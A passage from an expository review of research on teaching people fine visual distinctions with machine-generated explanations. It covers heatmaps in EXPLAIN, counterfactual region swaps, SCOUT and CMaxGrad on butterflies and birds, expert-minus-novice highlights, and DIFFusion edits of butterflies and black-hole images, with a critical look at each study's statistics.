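These maps are rough. The network in EXPLAIN reduced each photograph to a grid of about 16 by 16 cells, so the thin line on a Viceroy's hindwing would appear as a blob. Zhou and colleagues think that adding up the grid this way encourages a network to find the whole extent of an object, while a network that kept only the strongest response would find only one part. This helps with locating objects but may be a drawback for telling two similar butterflies apart, as with the heatmaps that Merlin's users dismissed as "just highlighting the bird". Grad-CAM, a later variant that works with more kinds of network, became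 a standard comparison in experiments on birds.

Some maps are also easier to read than others, and EXPLAIN estimates this from their entropy. If *e(j)* is the brightness of pixel *j*, from 0 to 1, and the map has *J* pixels, then:

```
difficulty = −(1/J) · Σ_j e(j)·log e(j)
```

A fully dark or fully bright pixel adds nothing to the score, and a pixel with a brightness of about 0.37 adds the most. A map with one sharp patch therefore counts as easy, and a grey haze counts as hard. The score doesn't depend on where the patch is, so a sharp patch over a torn wing tip would also count as easy.

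EXPLAIN also favours typical images, because STRICT tended to pick oddities. It measures how far an image lies from the others in its category, using the network's own features to define distance. Both measures become factors:

```
E = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·difficulty))
D = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·distance))
```

After each image, EXPLAIN multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by both factors. Mac Aodha and colleagues set β and γ to 1. One factor is close to 0.5 for a clear map and rises towards 1 for a hazy one. The other is close to 0.5 for a typical image and rises towards 1 for an unusual one. They reason that a learner will discount wrong rules more confidently if the explanation is easy to understand.

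But neither factor depends on the hypothesis. Multiplying all three weights in the butterfly example by 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.08 and 0.13, but the chances of drawing each rule remain 59%, 16% and 26%. In this model, a clear heatmap therefore changes the learner's beliefs no more than a hazy one does. To represent what heatmaps teach, the model would have to shift weight towards rules about the highlighted place.

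The factors do influence which image comes next, because EXPLAIN doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one when it compares candidates. For each candidate image it calculates:

```
remaining error = E · D · Σ_h weight(h) · error(h) · m(h,x)
```

Here *error(h)* is the share of all images that the hypothesis gets wrong. The multiplier *m(h,x)* is P(y|h,x) if the hypothesis gets this image wrong, and 1 otherwise. EXPLAIN picks the image with the lowest result. If two images contradict the same rules equally strongly, it picks the one with the clearer map or the more typical appearance. It may even pick such an image over one that contradicts more wrong rules.

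### The experiment with three sets of images

The butterfly collection had 2,224 photographs of five species. The Queen looks like the Monarch and the Viceroy from underneath, while the Red Admiral and the Cabbage White are easy to tell apart from the rest. The 1,125 retinal scans were normal or showed either macular edema or subretinal fluid. The 717 handwriting samples showed the Chinese characters for grass, mound and stem.

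Mac Aodha and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a collection and a teaching method, with about 40 people in each combination. Each worker sorted 20 teaching images and saw the true category after every answer. In the heatmap groups, the screen then alternated between the image and its map every half second. After the teaching images, workers sorted 20 new images without feedback. The table shows the average percentage correct on the new images.

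| Collection | Random images, no heatmap | Random images with heatmap | STRICT, no heatmap | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.20 | 67.31 | 65.00 | 68.33 |
| Retinal scans | 51.05 | 62.58 | 64.63 | 72.38 |
| Chinese characters | 47.05 | 58.90 | 51.91 | 46.35 |
| Chinese characters, revised method | – | – | 53.06 | 65.44 |

Guessing would give 20% on the butterflies and 33% on the other two collections.

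EXPLAIN did better than STRICT on butterflies and retinal scans, but the two programs showed different images, so the difference may not come from the heatmaps. Comparing the two groups that saw random images gives a better estimate of the heatmaps' effect. Adding heatmaps raised the average score by 2.1 points on butterflies, 11.5 on scans and 11.9 on characters. Both groups were told the true category after every answer, and neither saw a classifier's prediction it could copy, so these gains are fairly direct estimates of transfer.

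Mac Aodha and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied, but a later experiment allows a rough estimate. In *Scaling up Recognition in Expert Domains with Crowd-source Annotations*, Wang (2022) repeated the lessons with random images and no heatmaps. Learners averaged 63.15% on butterflies and 51.53% on characters, with standard deviations of about 18 and 24 points. If scores in the heatmap groups varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 would be about 4 points for butterflies and 5.5 for characters. The gain on butterflies could easily be due to chance. The gain on characters is a little over two standard errors, but it shrinks to about 7 points if Wang's average replaces the original baseline. Nobody repeated the lessons on scans, where the gain was about as large as on characters.

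Heatmaps may have helped more with the retinal scans because the scans are well aligned and have no distracting background. Mac Aodha and colleagues say this let the network highlight the features typical of each condition. The butterflies appear in varied poses, and in one example an unusual pose led to a poor heatmap for a Viceroy.

The average for butterflies also hides how little people learned about the difficult pair. In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2021) used the same five species, with 40 workers per experiment. After lessons with random images and no heatmaps, workers correctly identified 81% of Cabbage Whites and 77% of Red Admirals. They recognised only 48% of Viceroys and mistook another 42% for Monarchs. Mac Aodha and colleagues note that many of their learners still confused the three similar species after the lessons, but they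 give no scores for each species. Some of the maps do mark the black line on the Viceroy, but it is unknown whether anyone learned to use it.

### What went wrong with the characters

On the Chinese characters, people taught with EXPLAIN did about as badly as people who saw random images without heatmaps, and 12.6 points worse than people who saw random images with heatmaps. Since the EXPLAIN group also saw heatmaps, heatmaps in general can't have caused the 12.6-point gap.

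Mac Aodha and colleagues trace part of the failure to the fourth teaching image, which showed the same character as the third but looked very different. The great majority of learners got it wrong. In the test, the EXPLAIN group did worse on the character for grass, and the researchers suspect that the difficult early example had misled them. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw the same 20 images, so one bad choice affected them all, whereas each learner in the random groups saw a different series. Recruiting more learners would therefore give a more precise score for that one EXPLAIN series but would not show how well EXPLAIN usually chooses images.

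The bad choice may have come from how the network measures similarity. EXPLAIN represents the learner's possible rules as 100 simple classifiers that use the network's features. If two versions of a character have similar features but look unrelated to a person, EXPLAIN will be wrong about which images are typical and which mistakes people will make. Singla and colleagues had avoided this problem for butterflies and moths by inferring the features from the answers of 60 crowd workers.

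Mac Aodha and colleagues therefore asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, without telling them the categories. The groupings yielded 414,160 comparisons of the form "A is more like B than like C", which a program used to place the images in a new five-dimensional space. The researchers also checked all 717 heatmaps by eye. They judged 589 good and the other 128 bad, because those 128 did not clearly mark the parts that distinguish the character.

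They then recruited 81 new learners and assigned them at random to EXPLAIN or STRICT, both of which used the new space. EXPLAIN's average rose from 46.35% to 65.44%, the best result on the characters, while STRICT's rose only from 51.91% to 53.06%.

The small change for STRICT suggests that human similarity judgements were not enough on their own to produce EXPLAIN's recovery. The revised EXPLAIN also used hand-checked heatmaps. Good maps received a difficulty of 0 and bad ones a difficulty of 1,000, so the factor *E* was 0.5 for good maps and practically 1 for bad ones. The entropy formula can't give a value above about 0.37, which corresponds to a factor of 0.59 before a small adjustment for each category. The second experiment therefore favoured good maps far more strongly, based on a person's judgement of whether each map marked the right place. No group had the new space with the old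 entropy scores, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

### Choosing images or explaining them

Wang also taught people the same butterflies and characters with MaxGrad, a program that chooses images without adding heatmaps. MaxGrad trains a neural network to stand in for the student and repeatedly picks the image that is currently hardest for this network. With 20 teaching images and only the true category as feedback, workers reached 80.33% on butterflies and 81.89% on characters, well above EXPLAIN's best results.

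In a supplement to their paper, Wang and Vasconcelos added heatmaps to both random images and the images MaxGrad selected. These heatmaps are closer to contrastive explanations, though Wang and Vasconcelos call them counterfactual. When a worker mistakes a Viceroy for a Monarch, the heatmaps mark the regions that distinguish the two species. The table combines these results with Wang's for the same images without heatmaps.

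| Teaching images | Feedback | Butterflies | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | True category | 63.15 | 51.53 |
| Random | True category and contrastive heatmap | 74.60 | 71.13 |
| Chosen by MaxGrad | True category | 80.33 | 81.89 |
| Chosen by MaxGrad | True category and contrastive heatmap | 83.00 | 83.75 |

The heatmaps added 11 points on butterflies and 20 on characters when the images were chosen at random. When MaxGrad chose the images, they added 2.7 and 1.9 points, each less than its standard error. Perhaps a well-chosen series already lets people work out which part matters. MaxGrad and EXPLAIN were each tested with one fixed series per collection, and the groups may have included different sorts of workers. Even so, a teacher choosing between better examples and heatmaps should probably start with the examples.

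Wang and Vasconcelos also criticise EXPLAIN for showing the same heatmap whatever the learner answers. Someone who mistakes a Viceroy for a Monarch needs to see the hindwing line, while someone who mistakes it for a Cabbage White has missed something much more obvious.

Several features of the original experiment probably made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be in practice. Learners only saw maps for the true category, whereas someone who consults a classifier about an unfamiliar butterfly will sometimes get a map for the wrong species. Mac Aodha and colleagues also removed the teaching images that even the best rule in their model misclassified, although they describe no such filter for the test images. The test came straight after the lesson, so the scores don't show whether people remembered anything a day later.

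*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a study in which people who could not tell certain leaves apart saw examples with heatmaps. Class activation maps helped, but SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several slightly altered copies of an image, helped more. The textbook treats the result as people learning about leaves, because the classifier sorted the leaves well. However, the score counted how often people predicted the classifier's answer, so it measures simulatability.

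### Training people where to look

A heatmap shows a learner only where to look. *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise* (Roads, Mozer and Busey, 2016) divides visual expertise into attentional expertise, which is knowing where to look, and procedural expertise, which is knowing what to do with the information found there. Novices can't tell which places matter until they know how to use the information, and they can't learn to use it until they find the right places.

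Roads and colleagues tried to teach only the first skill, using fingerprints. They used the recorded eye movements of 12 fingerprint examiners instead of a classifier's heatmap. Examiners look at particular places even when they can't put a judgement into words.

Each of 12 novices looked freely at 16 pairs of prints for ten seconds per pair. For eight of the pairs, the novice then followed a blinking red spot that retraced one examiner's gaze, in 64 training trials of about half a minute each. Afterwards, the novices looked freely at all 16 pairs again. The researchers scored their gaze with a statistical model that estimated whether a sequence of eye movements was more likely to come from an expert or a novice.

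The novices' gaze became more like an expert's, as much on the eight untrained pairs as on the trained ones. Another 12 people followed the recorded gaze of other novices and showed no such change, so the shift did not come just from looking at fingerprints for 45 minutes.

A third group of 12 followed an expert's gaze recorded on a different pair of prints. The spots still led them to the middle of each print, where the ridges form their main patterns, but not to that print's small details. Their gaze also became more like an expert's overall, and the change was not significantly smaller than in the first group. People may therefore have learned mostly to look at the middle of a fingerprint. However, with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a further benefit from the details. People were also not randomly assigned to the three groups, which took part one after another.

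Mac Aodha and colleagues cite this study as support for the idea that highlighting helps novices classify images, but Roads and colleagues did not test that. They did not record whether people judged the prints correctly, partly because 26 of the 28 pairs in the collection matched, and they list the lack of accuracy data as a limitation. An experiment by Nalanagula, Greenstein and Gramopadhye, which Roads and colleagues summarise, provides somewhat closer evidence. Novices who had watched highlighted search paths on circuit boards detected defects better than a comparison group that had seen the boards without highlights. However, the two groups may have spent different amounts of time looking at the boards, so extra practice could explain some of the advantage.

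## Highlighted differences between bird species

Each heatmap in EXPLAIN concerns a single category. Three research groups have instead based highlights on a comparison, either between two species or between what experts and novices look at. All three tested their highlights on people using Caltech-UCSD Birds, a standard collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 species. The collection also records the positions of 15 parts, such as the bill, crown and throat, so researchers can check where a highlight falls.

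### Swapping regions until the answer changes

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) work out what would have to change in a photograph for the classifier to assign it to a different species. They copy regions into it from a second photograph, which the classifier already assigns to that other species. The explanation is the smallest set of copied regions that changes the classifier's answer. They copy regions because altering individual pixels could change the answer without showing a person anything meaningful.

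One example compares a Crested Auklet with a Red-faced Cormorant. An ordinary heatmap might mark the auklet's crown, slender neck and coloured beak, but the cormorant shares many of these features. The comparison highlights the beak. If the auklet's beak looked like the cormorant's, the classifier would give "cormorant" a higher probability.

The copying happens inside the network. Goyal and colleagues used a convolutional network called VGG-16, which identified 79.4% of new bird photographs correctly. Its filters reduce a photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell, and its last layers turn the grid into a probability for each species. A swap overwrites one cell of the first photograph's grid with the numbers from any cell of the second's:

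```
f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P·f(I′)
```

Here *f(I)* and *f(I′)* are the two grids, each written as a list of 49 cells, and *f(I\*)* is the edited grid. The vector *a* has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every one to keep. *P* rearranges the second grid so that each copied cell goes to the right place, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in *a*. The best explanation has the fewest 1s while still making the other species the most probable.

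Trying every combination would take too long. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps, and about 2.8 million ways to make two. The researchers use a greedy search instead:

1. Copy one cell from the second grid into one cell of the first.
2. Run the last layers of the network and record the probability of the other species.
3. Undo the swap, and repeat for all 2,401 pairs of cells.
4. Keep the swap that raised the probability most.
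5. If the classifier's answer is still the same, search again for the next swap.

This search can miss the smallest set of swaps, because it could pass over two swaps that do little alone but might change the answer together. On average it needed 5.3 swaps when the two species had similar features and 7.4 when the second species was chosen at random. The example pictures of birds show only the first swap, so they mark the region that most raises the other species' probability, which may not be enough to change the answer.

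Goyal and colleagues tested the search on artificial images that each had a single circle, square or triangle in one cell of a nine-cell grid, and it found the right cell every time. On the birds, the region highlighted in the first photograph depended on the second species, as it should. The search chose the same region 78% of the time when the second photograph was replaced with another of the same species, but only 42% of the time when it was replaced with one of a third species.

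Almost all the highlighted regions (97%) lay on the bird rather than the background, and at least three-quarters were near an annotated part. But the regions in the two photographs marked the same part only 20% of the time. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, a comparison that is of little use to a learner. *Making Heads or Tails*, a paper from 2022, addresses this problem with explanations that match corresponding parts of the two birds and name the parts and attributes that mattered most. It also reports that these explanations were more useful than earlier ones in lessons on bird species.

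### Lessons on Alpha and Bravo

To test whether the swaps could teach people, Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 machine learning graduate students. Each session covered two species, called Alpha and Bravo. The student sorted nine training photographs with a labelled example of each species in view, then five test photographs without examples or feedback. A session took just under four minutes, and students completed 6.2 sessions on average.

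The student got feedback only after a mistake. In some sessions, she was just told that her answer was wrong. In others, she also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. In the rest, she saw the photograph next to a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, with the swapped regions marked in both. Because there were only two options, being told that an answer was wrong revealed the right one in every session.

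| Feedback after a mistake | Correct on the unaided test | Out of five photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | 71.09% | 3.55 |
| Same, with Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% | 3.71 |
| Same, with counterfactual explanation | 78.77% | 3.94 |

The counterfactual explanations did better than both alternatives, but neither lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. The lead over feedback without an explanation reached 87% confidence. If the explanations did nothing, a gap that large would still appear about 13 times in 100. The lead over Grad-CAM reached only 51%, so chance alone would produce such a gap about half the time. Goyal and colleagues accept that the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study, but they conclude overall that counterfactual explanations can help to teach people.

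A student who made three mistakes in nine attempts saw only three explanations, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect even if the explanations were useful. Each explanation also came with a second photograph, which showed the other species in a matching pose. Comparing two birds side by side may teach people the difference without any marked regions, and the experiment had no group that saw the pairs unmarked.

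Machine learning students may be unusually good at interpreting marked regions. In a smaller study, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning took five sessions each. They scored 61.7% on the test after lessons without explanations and 72.4% after lessons with them. This gain of 10.7 points is larger than the students' 7.7, but it is based on only 225 test answers. If half of those followed lessons with explanations, the standard error of the difference would be at least 6 points. The gain is in the same direction as in the main experiment, but it is weak evidence about whether the students' background mattered.

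### Three maps multiplied together

The greedy search is slow because it runs part of the network thousands of times for one explanation. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, get a similar highlight without a search by multiplying three heatmaps. They later added these contrastive heatmaps to lessons on butterflies and Chinese characters.

Suppose the classifier assigns a photograph to species A and the learner wants to know why the bird isn't B. At each position *p* of the network's grid, SCOUT calculates:

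```
d(p) = a_A(p) · [max a_B − a_B(p)] · a_conf(p)
```

The value *a_A(p)* measures how much position *p* contributes to the score for A, and *a_B(p)* does the same for B. The bracket reverses the values in the map for B, so it is large where the evidence for B is weak. The last map, *a_conf*, shows which positions contribute to the classifier's confidence in its answer. The product is large only where all three factors are large.

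The Laysan Albatross has a yellow bill and the Sooty Albatross has a black one. As a made-up example, suppose their wings are similar and a photograph shows a Laysan.

| Region | Evidence for Laysan | Evidence for Sooty | Evidence for Sooty, reversed | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Wing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

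A heatmap for the Laysan Albatross alone would be brightest on the wing, which doesn't help tell the two birds apart. The product is brightest on the bill. SCOUT keeps the positions where the product exceeds a threshold and darkens or outlines the picture to mark them. It then does the same for a photograph of a Sooty Albatross with the roles reversed, so the learner sees the matching region on both birds.

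The confidence map is used because heatmaps for similar species tend to cover most of the bird, so subtracting one from another isolates little precise detail. Wang and Vasconcelos tried three measures of confidence. The simplest is the probability of the classifier's top answer. The second is higher when the probabilities are concentrated on a few species. The third, which gave the most accurate highlights, comes from a separate network trained to predict how difficult each image is.

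Another test compared SCOUT's highlights with the annotated parts of the birds, counting a part as correct if its recorded attributes, such as colour or shape, differed enough between the two species. With VGG-16 and a randomly chosen second species, SCOUT's precision was 0.84, against 0.76 for the region swaps. Learners most need help with lookalikes, but precision fell to 0.64 for SCOUT and 0.56 for the swaps when the second species was one that a weaker classifier had confused with the first.

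SCOUT was also faster. On that network, it produced about 26 explanations per second, while the region swaps took about 50 seconds per explanation. Speed matters for a teaching program that responds to whatever mistake a learner makes. The butterfly collection that Wang and Vasconcelos later used for teaching has 1,544 training photographs, each of which a learner could mistake for any of four other species. At these speeds, explaining every possible mistake would take SCOUT about four minutes and the region swaps about three and a half days.

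### What people learned about two warblers

Wang and Vasconcelos thought the earlier lessons were too easy, because colour alone was enough to tell the birds apart. They also worried that people could have learned from parts of the photographs outside the marked boxes. For their own experiment, they chose the Kentucky Warbler and the Hooded Warbler (*Setophaga citrina*), which both vary a lot in appearance and can't be told apart by colour alone. SCOUT's regions stayed bright while the rest of each photograph was dark, and the researchers asked learners not to let the dark areas distract them.

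Learners first saw 20 photographs and all chose "Don't know" for every one. They then studied ten pairs of birds with explanations. The final test had 20 photographs, no highlights and only two possible answers. Two other groups had the same kind of lesson with different highlighting.

| Lit during the lesson | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|
| Regions chosen by SCOUT | 95% |
| Whole photographs | 77% |
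| Random regions | 60% |

The comparison between groups is better evidence of SCOUT's effect than the rise in accuracy from chance level to 95% reported in the paper's abstract. The study didn't measure that rise, because only the first test let people answer "Don't know". Some people who gave that answer might have scored above 50% if they had had to choose.

The group that saw whole photographs is the control that Goyal and colleagues lacked. These learners also saw pairs of birds side by side, and their score of 77% suggests that people can learn a good deal from ten pairs without highlights. Learners who saw SCOUT's regions scored 18 points higher. The low score of the group with random regions makes it unlikely that any bright patch would have worked equally well. However, comparing SCOUT with that group overstates its value, because a random patch would often leave the distinguishing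 marks in the dark, and the researchers had told these learners to disregard the dark areas without telling them that the patches were random. The 18-point gain over whole photographs is therefore a fairer estimate of SCOUT's benefit than the 35-point gain over random regions.

Wang and Vasconcelos don't report how many people took part or how much scores varied, so it's hard to know how far to trust even the 18-point gap. If scores varied as much as in Wang's butterfly lessons, the standard error of the gap between two groups would be 4 points with 40 people in each group and 11 points with five. The result would be very strong in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. Wang repeated the three scores in a 2022 thesis, again without a sample size, and described them as preliminary results.

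The experiment also covered only one pair of species. If SCOUT happened to mark a clear difference between these two warblers, learners only had to remember that difference for 20 questions. On another pair, it might mark a part that both birds share. In Goyal and colleagues' study, each student worked through several pairs, so the results give a better idea of an average lesson, but they are much less impressive. Wang and Vasconcelos write that those results showed counterfactual feedback to be "much more effective" than telling people whether they were right, but a confidence level of 87% doesn't support that claim.

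### Explanations chosen for a likely mistake

In 2021, Wang and Vasconcelos built SCOUT into the image-choosing program MaxGrad. The result, CMaxGrad, chooses the images and the explanations together, instead of adding heatmaps to images that MaxGrad already chose.

MaxGrad picks the image that its stand-in for the student, a neural network, gets most badly wrong. CMaxGrad also considers how badly the network does when it has only the highlighted region to go on:

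```
value = α · difficulty(whole image) + (1 − α) · difficulty(highlighted region)
```

In the experiments, α is 0.5, so the two count equally. The program uses a similar formula to choose the photograph of the other species to show next to the first.

The stand-in network's mistake determines which images enter the lesson, but a real learner may make a different mistake, so the feedback depends on her answer. In the published example, the learner has mistaken a Viceroy for a Monarch. Circles on photographs of both butterflies show the line across the Viceroy's wing and the arrangement of white spots, the two features that wildlife guides recommend for telling the species apart.

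After 20 teaching images with explanations, crowd workers scored 84.10% on new butterflies and 84.63% on new characters, 3.8 and 2.7 points higher than workers taught by MaxGrad without explanations. Wang and Vasconcelos call the improvement significant, but each difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. Workers also scored only about a point higher when the images and explanations were chosen together than when explanations were added to MaxGrad's images afterwards. The explanations may help a little, but these results are no reason to expect another 18-point gain like the one for the warblers.

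#### Labelling gulls

These lessons were meant to produce labels for training classifiers. Experts' time is expensive, so Wang and Vasconcelos wanted experts to label a few photographs, from which crowd workers would learn to label the rest. They tried this on five species of gull, with 150 expert-labelled photographs from the Caltech-UCSD collection and 431 unlabelled ones from another. Each worker took a 20-image lesson and then labelled 30 photographs without help. Three workers labelled each photograph, and the majority decided its final label.

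The researchers then trained a classifier on all the labels and tested it on 149 more photographs.

| Training labels | Classifier's accuracy on gulls |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 58.3% |
| Experts' and workers' labels, after lessons from MaxGrad | 56.3% |
| Experts' and workers' labels, after lessons from CMaxGrad | 60.2% |

Compared with training on the experts' labels alone, adding labels from workers taught with explanations made the classifier slightly better, while adding labels from workers taught without them made it slightly worse. The difference between the two kinds of lesson was about six test photographs. It shrank to 1.8 points when the researchers used a training method designed for unreliable labels.

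This is also an indirect measure of what people learned. Wang and Vasconcelos had shown with butterflies that the kind of labeling mistake matters as well as the number. People mostly confuse particular pairs of species, and a classifier trained on labels with such mistakes was 5 to 10 points more accurate than one trained on labels with as many mistakes spread evenly. A lesson could therefore improve the classifier by changing which gulls people confuse, even if it didn't make people more accurate.

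The gull lessons come closer to the situation in which people would want such teaching, because the classifier that produced the explanations was far from expert. After training on the 150 expert labels, it got more than 40% of the test photographs wrong. Learners still saw the experts' correct labels, but there was less reason to trust the highlighted regions. With butterflies, the researchers noticed that when the classifier had only 300 labelled photographs to learn from, its highlights sometimes missed the marks that distinguish two species.

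### Subtracting what novices already notice

A highlight can also waste a learner's attention by pointing to something she would have noticed anyway. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, try to remove such highlights. They define the useful knowledge in a classifier as the image regions that an expert uses and a novice doesn't, with a trained classifier as the expert.

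Their program cuts each photograph into blocks of several sizes and learns a weight for each block, according to how much it helps to identify the species. These are the expert weights. To estimate what novices notice, Chang and colleagues used an existing set of descriptions by crowd workers, ten sentences for each photograph. A typical description mentions a long yellow beak, greyish feathers and some white on the crown. A second network learned to match these phrases to blocks of the photograph, which gives the novice weights. The program then subtracts:

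```
remaining weight = max(expert weight − novice weight, 0)
```

If the throat has an expert weight of 0.30 and a novice weight of 0.05, its remaining weight is 0.25. A beak with an expert weight of 0.25 and a novice weight of 0.40 is left out because people already mention it, even though it matters for identifying the bird.

Some of the remaining blocks may not be useful, so in a last step the program learns new weights for them, so that the classifier makes the same predictions from the novices' regions and the new ones together as from the expert's regions. Adding the best new region to the novices' regions kept about 91% of the classifier's performance, and adding three kept about 94%. For photographs without a description, another network learned to predict the new regions directly, and people did about equally well with the predicted regions.

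#### Retrying 2,407 mistakes

Chang and colleagues first gave 200 people 300 questions each. Each question showed a photograph of a bird, and people had to pick out the bird of the same species from five other photographs. The five birds belonged to different orders in the easy questions, as gulls and flamingos do, and to the same family in the hard ones. The researchers then selected 50 of the people, 15 from the weakest scorers, 20 from the middle and 15 from the strongest.

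These 50 people had made 2,407 mistakes in 15,000 answers. They tried the same questions again at least 24 hours later, this time with the program's regions marked on the bird they had to match. With three regions marked, they corrected 53.39% of their mistakes on average. The weakest, middle and strongest scorers corrected similar shares, between 52.6% and 54.9%. Results got worse with seven regions, and participants said they couldn't make sense of such crowded pictures.

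Blind guessing among five photographs would correct 20% of the mistakes, or 25% if people remembered their wrong answers and avoided them. But these people had answered 84% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, so they weren't guessing blindly, and many of their mistakes were probably close decisions between two similar birds. Someone torn between two photographs, one of them right, will correct half her mistakes on a second attempt without any help. The 53.39% is therefore hard to interpret without another retest for comparison.

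Ideally, some people would have retried the questions with nothing marked. Chang and colleagues don't report such a group, but they did repeat the test with other regions marked.

| Regions marked on the bird | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| What novices notice | 40.02% |
| What the expert classifier uses | 47.05% |
| What the classifier uses, minus what novices notice | 53.39% |

Marking what people already notice should help them very little, so the 40% of mistakes they corrected with those marks is probably close to what they would correct on a second attempt without help. If so, the program's regions account for about 13 points of the 53% corrected with them. They also did 6 points better than the classifier's own regions, which supports subtracting what novices notice. The size of that advantage depends on how one estimates what novices notice. People corrected between 48% and 50%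 of their mistakes when the researchers based the estimate on people's drawings of birds, regions that players had picked in an online game, or a classifier that knew only the orders of birds, instead of on written descriptions.

All these comparisons appear to use the same 50 people and their mistakes. People may do better on a question just because they have seen it several times, and the paper doesn't give the order of the tests. A similar experiment with flowers, in which people corrected 69.39% of their mistakes, included no comparison with other regions.

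The scores also leave out any correct answers that the highlights led people to change to wrong ones. To hide which questions people had got wrong, Chang and colleagues mixed in questions that people had first answered correctly, but excluded the new answers to those questions from the results. About 12,600 of the first answers were right, and the highlights helped people correct roughly 1,300 mistakes. If the highlights had also led people to change one in ten of their correct answers to a wrong one, the overall gain would have been close to zero.

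The marked regions don't reveal the answer, which is a strength of the design. Someone who sees a circle around a gull's wing still has to compare that wing with five others. The extra corrections therefore suggest that people could use the regions, which is necessary for learning from them.

The scores measure accuracy with assistance, because the marks were on the same photograph that each person had to identify. The 2021 paper reports no test without the marks, so we can't tell whether people learned to recognize the birds on their own. Someone who identified a gull by looking at its circled wing may remember to check the wing next time, or may still need the circle.

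## Generated before-and-after images of black holes and butterflies

Highlights show a learner where two species differ, but not how. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that is meant to show the difference itself. DIFFusion takes a real photograph of a Monarch and redraws the same butterfly as a Viceroy, and the learner watches one picture turn into the other. If the edit works, a black line appears across the hindwing and little else changes. The region swaps for birds happened inside the classifier's network, so they produced no picture of the altered bird.

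Chiquier and colleagues also wanted to teach distinctions that experts can't describe. They used images from computer simulations of gas swirling around a black hole. Each simulation assumes one of two regimes, MAD (magnetically arrested) or SANE (standard and normal evolution). The simulation's settings determine the correct label for each image, but according to the paper, astronomers have no established description of how the two kinds of image differ.

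### How DIFFusion edits a photograph

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up gradually, guided by a description of what the picture should show. Each step has the form:

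```
x_(t−1) = μ(x_t, c) + σ_t · z_t
```

Here *x_t* is the picture at step *t*, and a higher *t* means more noise. The network uses the description *c* to calculate *μ*, its estimate of a slightly cleaner picture. The model then adds fresh random noise *z_t*, scaled by *σ_t*, so the same description gives a different picture each time.

To edit an existing photograph, DIFFusion has to find the noise that would have produced it. It makes a noisy copy of the photograph for every step and rearranges the formula:

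```
z_t = (x_(t−1) − μ(x_t, c)) / σ_t
```

Running the model again with these values of *z* and the same description reproduces the original photograph. If the description changes but the noise stays the same, the new picture keeps much of what was specific to the original.

The description is a vector, a long list of numbers that an existing network called CLIP calculates from the photograph. DIFFusion averages the vectors for each species, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the vector of the photograph it is editing:

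```
Δc = average vector of Viceroys − average vector of Monarchs
ĉ  = c + ω · Δc
```

The number *ω* sets the strength of the shift. As a made-up example, suppose the vector had only two numbers, one for the line on the hindwing and one for how far the wings are open. (CLIP's real numbers don't have such tidy meanings.)

| | Line | Open wings |
|---|---|---|
| Average Monarch | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average Viceroy | 0.5 | 0.6 |
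| Difference, Δc | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One particular Monarch | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same Monarch after a shift with ω = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

This Monarch's wings are unusually wide open, and they stay that way because the two species don't differ in this respect on average. For black holes and butterflies, Chiquier and colleagues set *ω* to 2, which moves the description by twice the difference between the averages.

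DIFFusion then regenerates the picture from the recovered noise and the new description. It can skip some of the early, noisiest steps, and skipping more of them keeps the result closer to the original. It makes up to ten versions, starting with the smallest edit, and keeps the first one that an ensemble of three image classifiers assigns to the other category.

In tests, this procedure changed the ensemble's answer for every black hole and every butterfly. The diffusion model needed extra training on butterfly pictures, without which only 31% of the butterfly edits succeeded. For most of the collections, about 50 images per category were enough, and adding more did not bring the edits closer to the originals.

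### Differences between two sets of pictures

DIFFusion takes the direction of an edit from the labelled photographs and uses its classifiers only to check the finished edit. A before-and-after pair therefore shows how two sets of photographs differ, as far as CLIP's embeddings capture the difference, but not what any of the three classifiers relied on.

Other programs do use a classifier to guide the edit. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) describe one for images of the retina in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*. At each step of noise removal, the program calculates which changes would make a classifier more confident of the target diagnosis and shifts the image in that direction. The edited image shows which features the classifier uses to detect the disease. Specialists could not tell the generated retinal photographs from real ones, but they spotted generated cross-sectional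 scans more often than chance. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using such images to train clinicians, but they did not test whether anyone learned from them.

Someone who wants to inspect a classifier needs this second kind of edit, but a learner who wants to identify butterflies has less reason to care how the classifier does it. If the classifier ignores the hindwing line and relies on the shade of orange, this kind of edit may change only the orange, while the average difference between the photographs should also include the line.

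Averages include every difference between the two sets, even those that don't help tell the species apart. If people tended to photograph Viceroys from closer up, the edit might enlarge the butterfly. A classifier at least learns to give more weight to features that predict the label. Chiquier and colleagues acknowledge that their arithmetic is very simple and gives little control over what changes.

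The researchers studied the edits and listed the differences they saw. SANE images have more uniform wisps of gas, and MAD images have a more prominent photon ring, a bright ring of light around the black hole. Viceroys have the line, a smaller head with fewer dots, and "scaley" spots. Wildlife guides confirm the line, but the paper reports no separate check of the heads, such as measuring them in real photographs.

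### Three minutes of study

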